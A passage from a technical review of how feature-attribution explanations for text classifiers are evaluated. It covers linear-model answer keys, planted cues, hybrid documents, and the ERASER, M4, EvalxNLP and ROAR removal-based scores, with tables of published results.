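The DistilBERT columns come from the DistilBERT without sentiment training, so there was no reason to expect its confidence to respond to opinion words. They are therefore poor evidence that all three methods fail on a neural network. The RoBERTa columns are more informative, although FRED's lead over LIME there is doubtful. FRED masked nearly twice as many words, and a variant of FRED that masked the same share as LIME scored 0.209. FRED also selects words by the effect of removing them, which is close to what this score measures.

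A second score in the paper is less sensitive to the length of the explanation. It averages the model's confidence as the placeholder replaces a method's highest-ranked words one after another, up to 20 words, and a lower score is better.

| Model (IMDb) | Accuracy | FRED | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.0% | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.880 | 0.964 |
| Decision tree | 70.0% | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.146 | 0.542 |
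| Random forest | 83.4% | 0.904 | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.987 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.204 | 0.295 | 0.475 | 0.777 |

Anchors ranks last on every model, but the other methods change places. SHAP beats LIME on logistic regression and on the random forest (a large collection of decision trees), while LIME beats SHAP on the single tree and on RoBERTa. Someone who chose SHAP for RoBERTa based on the logistic regression results would have picked the method with a much worse score on RoBERTa. The comparison uses one dataset and one score, without a random baseline, so it does not establish that LIME suits transformers better, but it does show that a ranking from a linear model may not hold for other models.

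Masking also affects the two kinds of model differently, which complicates the comparison. The placeholder is not in the logistic regression's vocabulary, so to that model a masked review is just a shorter review, and the weights apply to its word counts as usual. RoBERTa receives a sentence full of placeholders, which may be an out-of-distribution input, and its confidence may fall because the text is unusual as well as because a word is missing. The copies LIME makes by deleting words raise the same problem. Even if a method passes every test on bag-of-words models, those tests don't show how well it copes with sentences broken by masking or deletion.

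### Borrowed weights as a key for language models

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) also uses linear weights, in this case to judge written explanations. Patil asked DeepSeek-R1, a generative language model, to label texts and explain each label. The texts were 25,000 IMDb reviews, 7,458 news items from the AG News collection and 70,000 short descriptions of companies, films and other things. Patil trained two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regressions and linear support vector machines, on the same tasks. For each text, Patil listed the words and word pairs that contributed most for and against the classifier's predicted class, and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek's explanation.

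The average shares below are for the five strongest cues on each side, with logistic regression as the reference and slight variations in word form allowed.

| Texts | DeepSeek's label | Supporting cues mentioned | Contradicting cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| IMDb | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| AG News | correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| AG News | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
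| Descriptions | correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Descriptions | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |

Explanations of correct labels mention more supporting cues and fewer contradicting ones, and the support vector machines showed the same pattern. Patil describes this as agreement with an outside baseline, not faithfulness, but also suggests that it is evidence against the explanations being purely after-the-fact rationalizations.

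That suggestion does not follow from the pattern, which would appear even if DeepSeek first chose its label for unrelated reasons and then searched the text for words to justify it. Suppose a review is negative, the linear classifier labels it negative, and DeepSeek labels it positive. Any competent defence of the positive label will cite favourable words such as "great", which count against the classifier's label. When DeepSeek and the classifier agree, a defence of the label will cite words that support it.

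The weights also explain the linear classifier's predictions rather than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek labelled 96.5% of the IMDb reviews correctly, while linear classifiers using word counts have reached about 88%. If Patil's classifiers did about as well, they must have disagreed with DeepSeek on at least one review in twelve. In those cases, the supporting cues favour a label that DeepSeek did not choose. Even when the two agree, DeepSeek may have relied on a phrase or a plot summary that the word weights do not capture.

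Patil tested whether the borrowed cues affected DeepSeek's accuracy by removing them from the AG News items. Accuracy was 84.75% without the supporting words, 85.37% without randomly chosen words and 87.68% without the contradicting words. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting words turned 276 correct labels into errors and 230 errors into correct labels, a net loss of 46 correct labels out of 7,458 items. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. DeepSeek's accuracy on the intact texts was 84.7%, so removing the words that were supposed to matter most barely changed it.

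Removing contradicting words had a clearer effect, correcting 270 labels and making 98 correct ones wrong. But the classifier's prediction determines which words count as contradicting, so removing them edits the text towards the classifier's answer. In 2015, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun reported about 90% accuracy on AG News for a linear classifier with TF-IDF, so the classifier's answer would often have been better than DeepSeek's. The experiment shows that DeepSeek responds to some of these words. Testing whether its explanations mention the words it responded to would require comparing the effect of removing a word that an explanation mentions with that of removing one it omits.

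### What a pass is worth

Kindermans and colleagues showed that several popular methods for image classifiers did not give what they considered the correct explanation even of a linear model, although people were using those methods on networks with millions of parameters. Since a linear model is the simplest neural network, they argue, a method should work there before anyone trusts it elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau call it "a risky bet" to use methods without such guarantees on far more complex models. A failure on a linear model is also easy to diagnose. The model's behaviour is not in doubt, so one only has to check that the method and the answer key measure the same quantity from the same starting point.

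Passing a test on a linear model is weak evidence that an explanation method works, because very different methods pass. If the model uses plain word values without rescaling, four methods recover every contribution exactly: deleting one word at a time, multiplying each gradient by the word's value, integrated gradients, and Shapley values, with the last two starting from an empty text. A single interaction between two words is enough to make these methods disagree. For example, if a model's score is good − 2 × good × not, where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent, then on "not good", deletion and gradient times value give "good" −1 and "not" −2, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values give 0 and −1.

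A method that treats every model as linear could pass a benchmark of linear classifiers. It would still be wrong about every transformer that uses word order, and adding more linear classifiers would not reveal the fault. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* concludes that all the methods it tested eventually fail as the models become more complex, so a good score on simple models does not indicate where the failures begin.

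The two positions are compatible, since one concerns what a failure means and the other what a pass means. If a new method gets a linear classifier's contributions wrong, its developers need to explain the error before they try the method on anything larger. If it gets them right, it should next face a harder test. Rahnama and colleagues likewise propose their comparison as an "initial verification" to be followed by others. A paper that moves directly from a good score on logistic regression to a claim about language models leaves out the cases in which words change each other's meaning.

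## Neural classifiers trained on planted cues

Nobody can tell from a transformer's weights why it made a prediction, but a researcher who controls the training data can make the model rely on a known word. The researcher inserts the word into some of the training texts so that it determines their label, confirms on new texts that it also determines the trained model's predictions, and then checks whether an explanation ranks it first. This ground truth is less complete than a linear classifier's because it identifies only one thing the model relies on, but it is available for any model that a researcher can train.

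### Planting a cue and checking that the model learned it

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol with three kinds of cue, all using invented tokens. With a single-token cue, a text containing "#0" gets label 0 and a text containing "#1" gets label 1. With a context cue, "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token also occurs in the text. With an ordered pair, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label. The two-token cues imitate natural ones such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone would not show whether the reviewer liked the film.

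To plant a cue, they drew texts at random from a real dataset, inserted the cue's tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the cue. Adding these texts to the originals made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted a single special token into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so the token also appeared in texts where it didn't determine the label.

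They did this for SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. On each version they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time. This produced 18 models, each of which had to pass two checks:

- On new texts that all contained the cue, the model had to follow it almost every time. The lowest accuracy was 99.7%.
- A model of the same design, trained only on the original data, had to do no better than chance on those texts. These models all scored 50%, so nothing but the cue predicted the label.

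Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points at most, so the models had also learned the original task.

The checks are weaker for the context cue. Every text in that test set contains the extra token, so a model that ignored it and used only "#0" and "#1" would also score 100%. The stray tokens in the training data make this less likely, but neither check rules it out. If it happened, an explanation that ranked the extra token low would be correct but would score lower.

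### The best method depends on the cue and the model

Bastings and colleagues scored each method on precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, using the top token for single-token cues and the top two for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find the whole cue. The table gives precision on IMDb, where random rankings scored 0.01 or less.

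| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient (average) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × word vector | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
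| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Four of the five methods find the single token in the LSTM every time, so they would all get the same score on a benchmark with only that cue. On the context cue, their scores range from 0.35 to 0.71. Results also depend on the model. The length of the gradient works best for BERT on both two-token cues, but it finds only about half of the tokens for the LSTM.

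Small choices within a method can matter more than the choice of method. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients but differ in how they reduce each word's gradient vector to one number. Averaging the vector's components lets positive and negative ones cancel out, and Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for another group's success rate of only 12–13% at finding single-token cues. For integrated gradients, the choice of blank input matters. On SST-2 with the ordered pair, precision for BERT was 0.71 with a blank input of mask tokens and 0.14 with one of padding tokens. LIME needs enough copies of the text. On the toxicity data, going from 100 copies to 1,000 raised its precision for BERT's single-token cue from 0.67 to 0.98.

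Mean rank can also reveal a failure that precision hides. On BERT's context cue, LIME had a decent precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97, while the length of the gradient had a mean rank of 2, the best possible score. LIME usually ranked one of the two tokens near the top but often ranked the other far below it. An engineer who looked at the top ten words would then see half of the rule.

These figures all come from a single run with one trained model per setting, so small differences between methods may be noise. The large reversals between BERT and the LSTM are less likely to be noise because they recur across the three datasets.

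### Changing labels instead of texts

Invented tokens make the texts unnatural. *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) changes only the labels. For example, a rule could mark every review that mentions cotton candy as positive. A model trained on such data should label "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive, and a faithful explanation should name "cotton" and "candy".

The researchers picked two words at random, found every training review that contained both, and applied a rule that gave all of these reviews whichever label had been less common among them. They tested explanations only if the trained model agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the held-out reviews containing both words, and average agreement was 95%. The correct explanation was the two words, and a method's score was the share of these words that appeared among its top one to five. They scored only reviews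 whose labels the rule had reversed, since the ordinary evidence in those reviews points to the original label.

Sippy and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and greedy deletion, which works much like the greedy method in LIME's 2016 test. Greedy deletion was usually the best or close to it on random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network. This surprised them, because greedy deletion ignores interactions between words. But their rule applies only when both words are present, so deleting either one should undo it, which suits a method that deletes words one at a time. A rule that either of two words could trigger would have been much harder for it, as the "food" example showed for decision trees. All the classifiers used a bag of words, so the ranking may not carry over to transformers.

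Ordinary words also tend to occur with particular other words. If the cue "candy" nearly always occurs with "fairground" in the training reviews, the model may learn to rely on "fairground", and an explanation that correctly names it will be penalized. Sippy and colleagues therefore repeat the test with different words and use the scores only to compare methods. This helps if the unfair penalties are equal for every method, but they may not be, because a method that is better at detecting the substitute word will be penalized more.

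In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this problem by writing each sentence in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differ only in words such as "she" and "his". BERT has to tell the versions apart, and the key consists of the words that change. Wilming and colleagues describe this as correctness with respect to the data, which differs from faithfulness. BERT may still react to a word for a social role that its earlier training linked to women. An explanation that revealed this would be faithful but wrong according to the key.

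A model can also ignore a perfect cue if the ordinary evidence is good enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) rule this out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by assigning the labels at random before they plant the cue. No model can then do much better than 50% without the cue, so high accuracy shows that the model uses it. They also point out that a model can rely on a cue's absence. If only positive texts contain the cue, the model may label a text negative because the cue is missing, and no word in that text is the right one to highlight.

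### Documents stitched together from different classes

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and builds unusual test texts. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time. If a classifier labels a hybrid document positive, the evidence should be in sentences from positive reviews. An explanation is therefore correct if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class.

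This key needs no human annotators, so it can count cues that people miss as correct. In the newsgroup collection, 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname "Kolstad" are in posts about electronics. One explanation method highlighted the name, but a human annotator had not marked it. The key is also coarse, because any word from a suitable sentence counts, even "the". Positive reviews contain neutral and negative sentences, so Poerner and colleagues trust the scores only for comparing methods. Randomly picked words counted as correct about 68% of the time on Yelp and 21% on the newsgroups, which have 20 classes.

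LIMSSE, the paper's variant of LIME, did best overall. It queries the model on short runs of consecutive words, and it scored 0.91 to 0.94 on Yelp, depending on the network. It did badly when the evidence was further away. In a second test, networks predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the correct explanation was the verb's subject. LIMSSE picked the subject 62–67% of the time, no better than always picking the word just before the verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, picked it 86–91% of the time.

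Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, apply a similar idea to all the scores in an explanation. They join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class, and use only texts that the model classifies correctly on their own. Scores in favour of the target class should fall on texts from that class, and scores against it should fall on the others. The TextFocus score is

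correctly placed importance / total importance,

after dividing each text's scores by its length. Take a mosaic of "great service" and "poor drinks" with positive as the target. If a method gives "great" +0.6, "service" −0.1, "poor" −0.4 and "drinks" +0.1, it has placed 1.0 out of 1.2 correctly and scores 0.83. Chance is about 0.5. As a check, they explained a DistilBERT with random weights, which averaged 0.51 on SST-2, against 0.91 for the trained model.

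| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Tweets labelled by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, scored about 0.5 on all three datasets.

These results partly contradict those from planted cues. The length of the gradient found nearly every cue in BERT, but on the Yelp hybrids it scored 0.61 to 0.70, no better than random picks. Poerner and colleagues suggest this is because a length is never negative, so it cannot separate words that support a label from words that oppose it. This matters much more when a text contains strong words on both sides than when one planted token dominates. The networks also differed, since none of Poerner's was a transformer. Finding a suspicious token in BERT may therefore require a different method from finding which sentences favoured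 a verdict.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) extends stitching to generative models. It joins a story passage to a science passage and a question that the science passage answers. The explanation should point to the science passage. But one question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a language model may know without the passage. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns methods that trace an output to training documents, addresses this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so the documents that define each fact are its only possible source.

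### Weak and scattered cues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested planted cues weaker than the extreme case where the cue always determines the label. They put one actor's name into some positive IMDb reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2 correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews containing the original actor's name and 54% of those containing the name associated with negative reviews. The latter name influenced the model, but other evidence outweighed it in more than half of these reviews. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

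For the weaker cue, the planted name should not rank first in every explanation. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore test only whether a method gives the planted name a larger score than a random name in the same review. LIME and their new method, which uses the model's attention heads, separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The test does not show how large the planted name's score should be, because nobody knows how much the name contributed to each decision.

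A strong cue can also be scattered through the text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a reader of the heat map would have had no reason to think the model relied on them. Models that select a rationale before classifying did much better, selecting almost only articles. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, some of these models also selected those articles, which had no effect on the output.

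An explanation can score perfectly on a planted cue without conveying the rule. For an ordered pair, the correct answer is to highlight "#0" and "#1", whichever comes first, so a reader would learn that the two tokens matter but not that their order decides the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding unwanted patterns in text classifiers, describes each candidate pattern in words and as a small true-or-false program, which can express structure and relations as well as vocabulary.

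### Cues of this kind in real models

The main reply to these objections is that debugging often concerns such blatant cues, like the header words in the newsgroup posts. Bastings and colleagues also cite toxicity classifiers that react to words for social identities, and BERT models that largely ignore a film review's text when it contains a numerical rating. They also argue that word highlights are suited to finding this kind of fault, since a person could hardly work out a grammatical rule from a dozen heat maps. A method that cannot find a single decisive token is therefore a poor tool for debugging.

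Passing the benchmark is less reassuring, because the researcher knows which token to look for and an engineer does not. An engineer would easily notice "#0" at the top of a heat map but could easily overlook "the", and engineers most need help with the faults they would not notice themselves.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining a real model, in which one trains a similar model that is certain to rely on a known cue and checks whether the chosen method finds it. Because the rankings change so much with the cue and the model, a dry run with a cue that resembles the suspected fault is a better guide than any published ranking. It also takes little compute for small classifiers. All the experiments by Bastings and colleagues together took 35 hours on four-core accelerators.

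## Scoring an explanation by removing words

When there is no planted cue, researchers usually judge an explanation by the model's behaviour. If the words in an explanation mattered, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only those words should roughly preserve it. This test needs no annotators or retraining, so it works with any classifier a researcher can run.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

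DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores that later work has widely adopted. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive with a confidence of 0.95. Its confidence is 0.40 without the rationale and 0.90 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, because a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

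A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. In the review that called a film "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable", a rationale containing one of those words could do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. In "not bad", deleting "not" may reverse the label, but "not" alone would hardly suggest a positive review. Sun found a similar split between forms of explanation. Single tokens or pairs of tokens had the best comprehensiveness in all twelve comparisons. Longer phrases did worse on comprehensiveness because they often included words that did not contribute to the prediction. They did well on sufficiency, perhaps because a phrase makes more sense on its own.

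Either score can be negative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a positive sentence about a film, where the model is more confident when given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. Sufficiency therefore depends on the other words in the sentence as well as on the rationale, and it also depends on the model. When they kept only the words that people had marked, BERT's confidence in the label generally fell, while ModernBERT's, a newer encoder's, generally rose. They conclude that sufficiency can rank explanation methods but that a high or low value means little by itself.

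### From a ranking to one number

Both formulas need a definite set of words, but an attribution method gives every token a score. The size of the set matters, since a rationale containing the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of 0. One solution in ERASER is to take as many top-ranked tokens as people marked on average in the dataset.

The other solution is to try several cut-offs and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues adapted this from a test of image heat maps by Samek and colleagues, which, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, replaced square regions of a picture in order of importance. ERASER deletes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and also counts a step at which nothing is deleted:

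| Top-ranked tokens deleted | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Drop | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The drops add up to 1.27, and dividing by six gives 0.21. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) because it corresponds to the area between the starting level and the falling curve on a graph of confidence against deletion steps. AOPC sufficiency works the same way, except that each step keeps the top tokens and deletes the rest.

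Because of the zero step, AOPC comprehensiveness would be only 0.83 even if every deletion took the confidence from 1 to 0. Three of the five deletions remove 10% of the text or less, so the score favors methods that rank the decisive words at the very top. The score also depends on the cut-offs. Without the 1% and 5% steps, the same explanation would score 0.29.

### ERASER's texts and models

ERASER, which appeared at a conference in 2020, combines seven existing datasets with human rationales. Only one of them consists of reviews.

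| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per text | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 16 | 0.960 |
| CoS-E | answer common-sense questions with five options | 28 | 0.487 |
| MultiRC | judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 0.655 |
| FEVER | check a claim against a source text | 327 | 0.870 |
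| Film reviews | label the review positive or negative | 774 | 0.970 |
| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.471 |
| Evidence Inference | find a treatment's effect in a report of a clinical trial | 4,761 | 0.429 |

The scores are accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the rest. For the five datasets with shorter texts, the classifier fed BERT's token vectors into an LSTM. DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on the two datasets with the longest texts, so they used GloVe, an older set of vectors in which a word has the same vector in every context. They explained each classifier with gradients, attention and LIME, and used random scores as a baseline.

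Many of the original annotators had marked enough text to justify a label but not all the evidence for it. A method could therefore lose points for finding real evidence that an annotator had skipped. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in some texts. This took about five minutes for a film review and about half an hour for a trial report, which medical professionals had to annotate. The new annotators marked 19% of the text in film reviews, compared with 7–9% originally.

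### Agreement with people as a score

Suppose a person marks "great service" in "poor drinks, decent food, great service", and a method selects "food, great service". ERASER's first measure of agreement is intersection over union, the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. Here it is 2/3, which counts as a match because it is above 0.5. Token F1 combines precision (the person marked 2/3 of the tokens the method selected) and recall (the method selected every token the person marked) into a score of 0.8. A method that selected only "great" would find the word that carries the opinion but fail to match, because its intersection over union would be exactly 0.5.

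For attributions, ERASER uses the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and recall across the whole ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, but the score for a random ranking varies by dataset. The highest AUPRC in ERASER's results is 0.606, for attention on CoS-E, where a random ranking scored 0.594.

These measures concern plausibility, and a model can classify well using words that people would not mark. DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that first select words and then classify the text from those words alone. On e-SNLI, a version trained with human rationales had a classification score of 0.917 and a token F1 of 0.692. A version trained only on the labels classified almost as well (0.903), but its token F1 was 0.379.

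Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether explanations that agree more with people are also more faithful. For three generative language models on e-SNLI, they measured each explanation's overlap with the human rationale and how often its words preserved the model's output better than random selections of the same size. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 texts per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

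People also disagree about what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues report substantial agreement between annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.62 to 0.85. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) found agreement of only 0.29 on BoolQ by a similar measure, though its four annotators had only three texts per dataset in common. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, records such disagreement in its answer key by grading each token by how much the annotators agreed on it.

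### The film reviews: people prefer attention, deletion favours LIME

| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three methods by agreement with people gives the exact reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. LIME agreed with people little more than random scores did, yet deleting the words it scored highest had over three times the effect of deleting random words. All three methods easily beat random scores on sufficiency but differed little from one another.

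LIME's agreement may be low partly because people marked whole phrases in the film reviews, so a method that ranks one decisive word highly and the rest of its phrase low gets limited credit. The reversal does not hold on e-SNLI, where LIME beat attention on both agreement (0.513 to 0.395) and comprehensiveness (0.437 to 0.105).

### A hard text needs a capable model

On the two datasets with the longest texts, most comprehensiveness scores were close to those of random rankings:

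| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

These were also the datasets on which the classifiers did badly. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 0.38 (averaged over the two answers), not far below the classifier's 0.471. Randomly deleting up to half of an article did not change this classifier's average confidence. As with the DistilBERT that had no sentiment training, low explanation scores on such a model do not show that the explanation methods failed.

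ERASER can't fully separate the effects of poor performance, long texts and older word vectors. The classifiers did respond at least somewhat to word removal, since keeping only LIME's top tokens raised confidence on BoolQ by 0.154 on average. But DeYoung and colleagues observe that when a model performs poorly overall, explanation methods tend to score only marginally differently from random rankings.

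Attention's high agreement with people on BoolQ and Evidence Inference may be an artefact of how AUPRC is calculated. Attention scored 0.525 and 0.506, while random scores reached only 0.074 and 0.014. If attention gave every token the same weight, a common way of calculating AUPRC would return the average of 1 and the share of marked tokens, or about 0.54 and 0.51. The reported values are close enough to these to suggest that the attention weights were nearly uniform.

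In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on shuffled punctuation marks with random labels, so the models had nothing to learn, and then applied six attribution methods. Comprehensiveness was at most 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0. The sufficiency scores would normally indicate excellent rationales and the comprehensiveness scores useless ones. Neither score showed that the plain gradient strongly favoured particular punctuation marks. The researchers suggest using such near-zero scores to check the model rather than the attribution methods.

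Tropeano and colleagues tested five newer generative models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which answered 78–87% of BoolQ's questions correctly. LIME's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. These scores cannot be compared directly with ERASER's, because the cut-offs differ and the standard version of BoolQ supplies a short passage instead of a whole article. It is more informative to compare Mistral 7B before and after the researchers removed 16 of its 32 attention layers. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 50.1%, and LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.344 to −0.003.

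However, a model that fails at a task does not always produce scores near zero. Llama 2 with 16 attention layers removed was right on only 49.1% of SST-2 sentences, chance level, but LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.246. A model's confidence can vary with the words even when its labels are unreliable. In this study, LIME also scored the words of the prompt, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from deleting the instructions. A hard dataset is therefore a useful test of an explanation method only if the model can do the task, which researchers have to check separately.

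### M4 and EvalxNLP

Later suites made such comparisons easier to run. *ferret* (2022), a toolkit for transformers, includes ERASER's two faithfulness scores and three measures of agreement with people.

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and on film reviews. The text models were the encoders DistilBERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE 2.0 and two sizes of BERT.

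M4 masks features from most to least important and averages the drop in the model's confidence, much as AOPC comprehensiveness does. It then repeats the process from least to most important and subtracts the second average from the first. The subtraction corrects for models that lose confidence whichever features are masked. On one image classifier, a random ranking of pixels scored 0.599 on the first average alone, not far below the 0.709 for integrated gradients. After the subtraction, the random ranking scored 0.008 and integrated gradients 0.377.

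No method was best for every model. LIME's combined score was above average for four of the five text models. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a similarity between LIME and the removal scores, which both measure what happens when words are removed. The same similarity may have helped LIME in ERASER. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that sentiment was their only text task.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit with eight attribution methods and three datasets: the film reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI. It uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove only part of a token's information instead of deleting the token. Its case study applies the toolkit to XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder, on the film reviews.

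The plain gradient had the best soft scores, with 0.251 for comprehensiveness and 0.0015 for sufficiency. But it came last on another faithfulness measure, which tracks how quickly the model's performance drops as the explanation method's top-ranked tokens are removed. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, came first on that measure but seventh on soft comprehensiveness, with 0.095. Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT was the most faithful method, particularly on the soft scores, but this is inconsistent with their own table.

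SHAP agreed best with people, with an AUPRC of 0.290. The other seven methods scored between 0.245 and 0.256, slightly below the 0.259 for random scores on film reviews in ERASER. The two studies split texts into tokens differently, so this comparison is rough. The case study reports no random baseline of its own, so it is unclear whether those seven methods agreed with people any better than chance.

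## How removal scores mislead and how they have been corrected

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how a model responds to texts that nobody would write. Deleting the half of the words ranked most important in a film review might leave "the is and I it was". As with the masked reviews given to RoBERTa, the model's confidence may drop because the text is damaged as well as because important words are missing, and the score does not separate the two effects.

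### Damaged texts

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) traces this problem to training. Suppose a researcher replaces words with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. If the classifier never saw that token in a labelled review, the labelled data doesn't determine whether the token should count as positive, negative or neutral. The classifier's response then depends on its initial weights and on whatever it learned before it saw any reviews. Two classifiers that agree on every real review could therefore respond differently to the same masked review, so the same explanation could get different scores.

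They compared five ways of removing a word, including deleting it, masking it and replacing its vector with zeros, and found that some produce more unusual inputs than others. To correct for this, they trained the classifier on both the original texts and randomly masked copies, with the labels unchanged. This lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words.

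Explanations often scored worse on the models trained this way, so part of the original scores may have come from damage to the text. But a model trained on incomplete reviews may also have learned to use more of the words in each one, so removing a few would affect its predictions less.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) for images in 2019. To apply it to text, a researcher masks the top-ranked 10% of words in every text in the dataset, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. Each model has learned from masked texts, so the masks are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than it does when random words are masked, the explanation method has found information needed for the task.

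Redundant words can make a faithful explanation score badly on this test. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies only on "great", a faithful explanation would name only that word. After "great" is masked, the retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks useless. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore compute a new explanation from each retrained model before masking more words. The second explanation would name "liked", which would be masked in the next round.

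One test used an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which carry the same information about the label. Recursive ROAR correctly removed those four first, unlike plain ROAR. On hospital records of diabetes patients, only the recursive version showed that the gradient was better than random.

To get a single number, they plot accuracy against the share of masked words and measure the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the explanation method. They divide it by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked. A score of 100% means that the first masking step removed everything useful, 0 means the method did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse. These are some of the results, averaged over five trained models:

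| Texts | Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | Gradient | 3.1% | 25.4% |
| IMDb reviews | Integrated gradients | 32.5% | 35.1% |
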